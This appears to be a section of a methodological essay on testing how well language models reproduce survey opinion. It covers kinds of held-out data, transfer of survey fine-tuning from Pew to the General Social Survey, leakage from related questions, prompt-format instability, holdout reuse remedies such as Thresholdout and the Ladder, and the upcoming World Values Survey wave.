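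Cao and colleagues' experiment is a small trial of the idea, since it gave seven models the same survey training. Training narrowed the gap in similarity between the best and worst models from 0.152 to 0.025. Llama3-8B-Instruct rose from last place to second, while its base version fell from first to fifth. The final ranking may be a fairer guide to what the models can learn, but the final scores are close. Shuffling the answer options lowered the trained Llama3-8B-Instruct's score by more than the final gap between first and last place.

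## What held-out questions can and cannot detect

Cao and colleagues scored their seven trained models partly on questions left out of training, as most careful studies do. Data kept back for testing are called a holdout, and researchers can hold out other things besides questions. The table shows which failures each kind of holdout can expose.

| Held out | Example | Failure it can expose | Failure it misses |
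|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | WorldValuesBench | Memorised answers of individual people | Memorised national answers to the same questions |
| Countries | Eren and colleagues' prompt search | Corrections that work only for the countries used in tuning | Errors specific to the questions |
| Questions | Nie and colleagues' value descriptions | Memorised items | Answers carried over from closely related items |
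| Topics | Cao and colleagues' questions on politics | Reliance on related items | Habits that suit one institute's surveys |
| A survey family | Suh and colleagues' General Social Survey test | Habits tied to one institute's wording and answer scales | General skill at multiple-choice surveys |
| A later survey wave | The late-2026 polls in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* | Recall of published results | Recall of older results, where opinion has hardly changed |

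None of these holdouts tests behaviour. Nie and colleagues' models rated conformity lower on new descriptions, but their verdicts did not shift as intended. A holdout also covers only the groups that researchers choose to score, so it can miss harm to other groups, such as the harm to the Chinese personas in Czolgowski and Iyasele's work.

### Training on Pew, testing on the General Social Survey

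The best evidence that survey training carries over to new questions comes from SubPOP, a dataset that Suh and colleagues built. Its training set pairs 3,229 questions from 53 waves of Pew's American Trends Panel with the answers of 22 groups, defined by traits such as region, income, party and religion. Suh and colleagues trained four models to reproduce each group's answer distribution, using the same loss and low-rank method as Cao and colleagues.

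They then tested the models on two sets of new questions. About 500 came from OpinionQA, which draws on 14 other waves of the same Pew panel. Another 133 came from the 2022 General Social Survey, which a different institute designs and runs with its own sample. The table gives the normalised Wasserstein distance, averaged over questions and groups. The last two columns give the reduction from training as a share of the gap between the untrained model's distance and the human sampling floor.

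| Model | Pew: before | Pew: after | General Social Survey: before | General Social Survey: after | Gap closed: Pew | Gap closed: General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 | 47% | 49% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.196 | 0.113 | 49% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.187 | 0.115 | 47% | 47% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 | 41% | 50% |

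Before training, Llama-2-7B did no better on the General Social Survey than a blind guess, which scores 0.208. Training lowered its score about halfway to the floor of 0.033.

The gain is hard to explain by memorisation of the training items, because it did not shrink on another institute's questions. It should have vanished there if the models had only stored Pew's answers, and shrunk if they had only learned Pew's style. The General Social Survey is public, so the models' original training text may have included its results. But Llama-2-7B was still doing no better than guessing after that original training, so survey training could at most have helped the models retrieve those results.

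Testing on a different survey family did expose one weakness that new Pew questions had not. Suh and colleagues also used the chat version of Llama-2-7B as a starting point for training. After training, it scored about the same as the base version on the Pew questions, at 0.109 against 0.106 (lower is better), but much worse on the General Social Survey, at 0.148 against 0.121.

### What the models had learned

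Every prompt first states a fact about the respondent, such as living in the South, so all these scores measure how well a model predicts a group's answers, not how it answers by default.

When a model is trained to predict how groups answer surveys, some of its improvement is specific to the group named in the prompt. Suh and colleagues compared the model's answers for each education level with the human answers for every level. Before training, naming a level did not change the model's answers in a sensible way. After training, the distances between model and human answers roughly followed the human pattern, in which people with similar schooling answer similarly. The training data included only two of the six levels, so the model had not simply memorized a profile for each one.

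Other results suggest that much of the gain was general. For Llama-2-7B on OpinionQA, training closed an average of 46.7 percent of the gap for the 22 groups in the training data and 43.1 percent for groups that were not in it. The model may have learned how traits such as age relate to opinion, but most of the gain could also have come from learning how Americans in general answer polls. Training on a random quarter of the data gave three of the models 72 to 78 percent of the improvement they got from the full set, which would make sense if most of the improvement came from broad patterns that a model can learn from almost any few hundred questions.

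Progress after that is slow. Suh and colleagues extrapolate from their results that Mistral-7B would need 25 times as much data to reach 0.07 on OpinionQA. That is about 80,000 questions, or more than 60 years of the American Trends Panel at its current rate of about 20 surveys a year.

### How related questions leak answers

A held-out question is a weak test if the training set contains a very similar one. Pew asked its panel how well AI designers take into account the views of Asian adults, and asked the same about Hispanic adults. In both cases, about half of White respondents said they were not sure. If a random split put one of these questions in the training set and the other in the test set, a model could score well on the test question by repeating its answer to the training question.

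Surveys contain many closely related questions, often by design. Psychologists build a scale by keeping items whose answers correlate, because several items measure a trait more reliably than one. A held-out item from a scale is therefore a poor test of a model trained on the other items. Suppose that the national averages on two questions have a correlation of 0.8. A model that had memorised the averages for the first question could account for 64 percent of the variation between countries on the second ($0.8^2$) without any other information. With a correlation of 0.2, it could account for 4 percent.

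Splitting by topic is stricter than splitting at random because it keeps most related questions on the same side of the split. Suh and colleagues kept whole survey waves out of training, which keeps many related questions together. They also searched for duplicates between the training set and OpinionQA by turning each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They found that a similarity threshold of 0.87 was enough to catch every pair that asked the same thing. They describe this check only for OpinionQA, and it is meant to catch only questions that ask the same thing, so it could leave a question about one ethnic group in the training set and a similar question about another in OpinionQA.

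Seeing similar questions doesn't always help a model predict a group's answers. Suh and colleagues gave models that had not been fine-tuned the five most similar training questions, along with the group's real answers. On OpinionQA, this made Llama-2-7B slightly worse (0.186 instead of 0.173, where lower is better), possibly because it also had to write its answer in an unfamiliar format. These small models made poor use of related answers in a prompt, but fine-tuning gives a model far more practice at using them.

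Training on a related topic did not always lead to a large improvement on OpinionQA. Of the 14 waves, Llama-2-7B improved least on guns, where its distance fell from 0.191 to 0.145, and no training wave was devoted to guns. It improved most on trust in science, from 0.159 to 0.053, and the training data included a wave on Covid, scientists and religion. But Mistral-7B barely improved on privacy and surveillance (0.128 to 0.116), even though the training data included a wave on Americans and their personal data.

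### How many questions a test needs

Some of these differences between topics are probably luck. If the gain from tuning varies from question to question with a standard deviation $s$, the standard error of the average gain over $n$ independent questions is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$

If $s$ is 0.08, the standard error with 6 questions is 0.033, so an average gain of 0.05 would be compatible with no real gain. With 133 questions, the standard error is 0.007, and Llama-2-7B's gain of 0.085 on the General Social Survey is about twelve standard errors from zero. The number of respondents doesn't change these standard errors, so Ziaei's six-question test is imprecise despite its 10,000 answers.

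Related questions make a test less precise than its length suggests. If questions come in groups of $m$ and the gains within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of questions is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

If 133 questions come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, they give the same precision as 36 independent questions, and the standard error rises from 0.007 to 0.013.

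The Pew results suggest that the correction is sometimes small. If gains varied independently by 0.08, the average gain per wave should vary by about 0.015, given the number of questions in each wave. For Llama-2-7B it varied by 0.017. On that assumption, even the poor result on guns could be chance. (The figures that Suh and colleagues list by wave for Llama-3-70B can't be used for this comparison, because they match figures in the list by group and are probably a copying error.)

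### When the answers depend on the format

These standard errors account for the choice of questions, but not for how the researcher asks them. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that variation from how questions are asked is often large enough to undermine survey-based claims about culture. They tested five then-leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

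One study took 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA that people in 15 countries had answered, then reversed the order of the options or asked models for the full text of an answer instead of its number. These format changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human answers, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reversing the options could therefore make a model seem to move from one country's values to another's.

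They next tested whether a match on some cultural dimensions predicts a match on others. They had the models answer Hofstede's questionnaire for 65 countries and sorted the countries into groups with similar scores on all six dimensions. Then they repeated the sorting with every smaller set of dimensions. With only one or two dimensions, the groups resembled the six-dimension groups barely more than they would by chance.

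The same was true of the human data, so the result mainly reflects Hofstede's dimensions, which measure fairly different things. The design also assigned each country to only one of the five models, so differences between countries can't be separated from differences between models. Still, a developer who tunes on individualism and power distance can't assume that the other four dimensions will change with them, and needs to test those separately.

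To test steering, Khan and colleagues told the models to answer as people from each of the 15 countries. With a hand-written prompt, the average distance between a model's answers and a country's was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. They then used DSPy to search for a better prompt, with half the questions for the search and half for testing, and the ratio fell to 1.94. Optimising the prompt clearly helped, since it removed about two-thirds of the distance. Khan and colleagues still read the result as a failure because, as they correctly point out, a random foreign country would be a better guide to a country's opinions than a model told to imitate it.

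The last of these experiments used cover letters instead of questionnaires. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models rated 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's dimensions. Khan and colleagues varied whether the model compared two letters or rated each separately, whether it gave reasons first, how many points the scale had, and whether it played a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Across these four details and six dimensions, the change had a statistically significant effect in 14 of 24 combinations. Asking for reasons had an effect of 0.770 on the preference between long-term and short-term orientation but only 0.015 on power distance.

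Some of these details matter, since people also judge options differently side by side than one at a time. Even so, the experiment is a reason for caution when using behaviour as a second measure, because a behavioural test can be as sensitive to its set-up as a survey.

In a further case study, Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in 11 countries. It favoured some countries over others when it had no neutral option, but chose "No preference" every time when that option was available.

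### Instability is not a Goodhart effect

Khan and colleagues did not train any models on surveys. Their results show that the score was often unreliable before anyone made it a target. Even their prompt search does not show a Goodhart effect, because they did not check a second measure.

Instability makes tuning less effective. In the example of the 100 candidates, alignment and error each had a variance of 1. If an unstable format raised the variance of the error to 4, the winning score would rise from 3.55 to about 5.61, but the winner's expected alignment would fall from 1.77 to 1.12.

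A researcher can separate the two problems by making the same format changes before and after tuning. If the score changes by the same amount both times, the measure was already unreliable before tuning. If it changes more after tuning, the model has probably learned something about the format used in training. In the simplest version of this test, the researcher holds out one answer format from tuning, as they would hold out a question.

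### How repeated use wears out a holdout

A holdout gives an unbiased score the first time a developer uses it. If the developer then tries 100 equally good versions of a model on the same 133 questions and keeps the best, the winner will look about 0.017 better than it is, assuming a standard error of 0.007 and independent noise. With six questions instead of 133, it will look 0.082 better, almost all of Llama-2-7B's gain on the General Social Survey.

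The damage can be worse when each attempt builds on the last. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst trying to predict coin flips from 10,000 columns of random numbers. The analyst kept the columns that seemed to predict the flips in both the training data and the holdout, then combined 500 of them. Accuracy on the holdout was over 63 percent, although no method can be expected to predict coin flips more than half the time. Each chosen column happened to correlate slightly with the flips in both sets, and combining the columns added these chance correlations together.

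Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the holdout. For a survey it would work like this:

1. An organiser locks away the holdout questions, and sets a threshold, such as 0.04, and a budget.
2. A developer submits a model. The organiser computes its average score on the tuning questions and on the holdout.
3. If the two scores differ by less than the threshold, give or take some random noise, the developer gets back the tuning score. The developer learns only that the score holds up.
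4. If they differ by more, the developer gets the holdout score with noise added, and the budget falls by one.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the organiser stops answering.

The developer can ask a huge number of questions as long as few of them reveal overfitting, because the other answers contain almost no information about the holdout. Thresholdout prevented the false result in the coin-flip simulation. In a second simulation, where 20 columns carried real information, the analyst could still find a good predictor.

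Survey fine-tuning would use up the budget quickly. The Llama3-8B-Instruct model that Cao and colleagues trained scored about 0.1 lower on new questions than on ones it had seen. With a threshold of 0.04, a gap that large would take a point from the budget on nearly every submission. Dwork and colleagues point out that any other estimate can replace the training score, so a developer could use the score on a separate set of validation questions.

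The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt (2015) designed for public competitions, is simpler. The organiser publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise the old score stays. Suppose the margin is 0.01 and a developer's best distance is 0.12. If a new model scores 0.115, the published score stays at 0.12 and the developer doesn't learn that the model was slightly better. If it scores 0.108, the organiser publishes 0.11. Because small gains stay hidden, the developer can't build on the ones that came from luck.

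In Blum and Hardt's analysis, the largest error in the published scores grows roughly as $(\log k/n)^{1/3}$ for $k$ submissions and $n$ test items. Under the usual practice of publishing every score, it can grow as $\sqrt k$. Their bound assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy is proportional to the number of accounts, so the test would have to be ten times as long if a company had ten accounts.

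Survey tests are too short for these guarantees to be of much use. For 100 submissions and 133 questions, Blum and Hardt's error bound is about 0.33, ignoring constants, while the gains in question are below 0.1. The theorem behind Thresholdout would require about 55 million questions to keep 100 answers within 0.05 of their true values with 95 percent confidence and a budget of ten. Dwork and colleagues say practical settings can be much looser, but their simulation used 10,000 items. Both proofs also assume the items are independent draws from one source, which related survey questions are not.

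The theory describes the worst case, however. When Blum and Hardt examined submissions to a real Kaggle competition, they found little overfitting, and the Ladder's ranking did not differ significantly from the original one. The algorithms suggest sensible practices: releasing scores rarely, rounding them, and ignoring small improvements. But these work only if the test answers are secret, and anyone can download the answers to the World Values Survey.

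### Secret and newly written questions

Developers can't train on a secret question, use it to choose prompts, or privately compute their own score on it. If the question is also newly written, no model can have read its survey results. If a tuned model did well on old questions but badly on new ones of the same kind, its success on the old ones would have come from recall or from luck in selection.

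Held-out questions are expensive because a representative sample of people has to answer them. They also become less useful once the organiser publishes the results, because developers may train the next generation of models on those results. An organiser could publish a few questions each year to show what the test is like and keep the rest secret.

The World Values Survey already has some of what this would require. In a notice recruiting investigators for its eighth wave, it said that each national team could add up to 40 questions of its own and would see the data before the public did. A team could use this period to collect and score models' predictions. With 40 questions and the same assumption about variation, the standard error would be about 0.013, small enough to detect a gain of 0.03 but not one of 0.01.

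Like any other set of held-out questions, a secret set leaves the questionnaire-alignment gap untouched.

### Older waves and the next one

Most studies use the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, which ran from 2017 to 2022. Nearly all its respondents answered before chatbots were in wide use, so their opinions are an independent standard. The data are also fixed, so different studies can be compared. But recent models may have been trained on the results.

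The eighth wave of the World Values Survey began in January 2024, with over 80 countries planned. Joint European fieldwork is scheduled later, through 2026 and 2027, under the European Values Study's *Cooperation agreement* (2023) with the World Values Survey. The two organisations will produce a combined file only after each has finished its own. The European Values Study reports that the first European country started in December 2025. As of early December 2026, the World Values Survey does not appear to have publicly released any wave 8 data.

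That makes the new wave of the World Values Survey a good but imperfect holdout for now. Under the agreement, the questionnaire was expected to be ready in late 2023, so the questions may already be in models' training data. National teams may also publish findings before the general release, and these could end up in training data too.

A later wave is an easier test than it looks, because many questions repeat and opinions on matters such as religion usually change slowly. If 60 percent of a country chose an answer in one wave and 62 percent choose it in the next, a model that memorised the old figure will miss by only two points. Researchers should therefore compare each model with a baseline that repeats the previous wave's answers. A model shows it can forecast opinion only if it beats this baseline, particularly on questions where opinion has moved.

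The people who answer the new wave may also have discussed politics, religion or family life with a chatbot. If those conversations moved their opinions towards the models' answers, survey-matching scores would rise even though no developer had brought a model closer to the public. A simple before-and-after comparison couldn't separate this effect from ordinary social change. Researchers could partly check for it by testing whether the match improved most among frequent chatbot users. But those users also tend to differ from other people in age and education, so researchers would need to know what the same people thought before they started using chatbots.

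An evaluation needs both waves, because the seventh is a better standard for what people thought without AI, while the eighth is a better test of whether a model is recalling published answers. Developers who use the eighth wave should finalize the model, prompt and scoring method before its data come out, because it will then be as public as the seventh.
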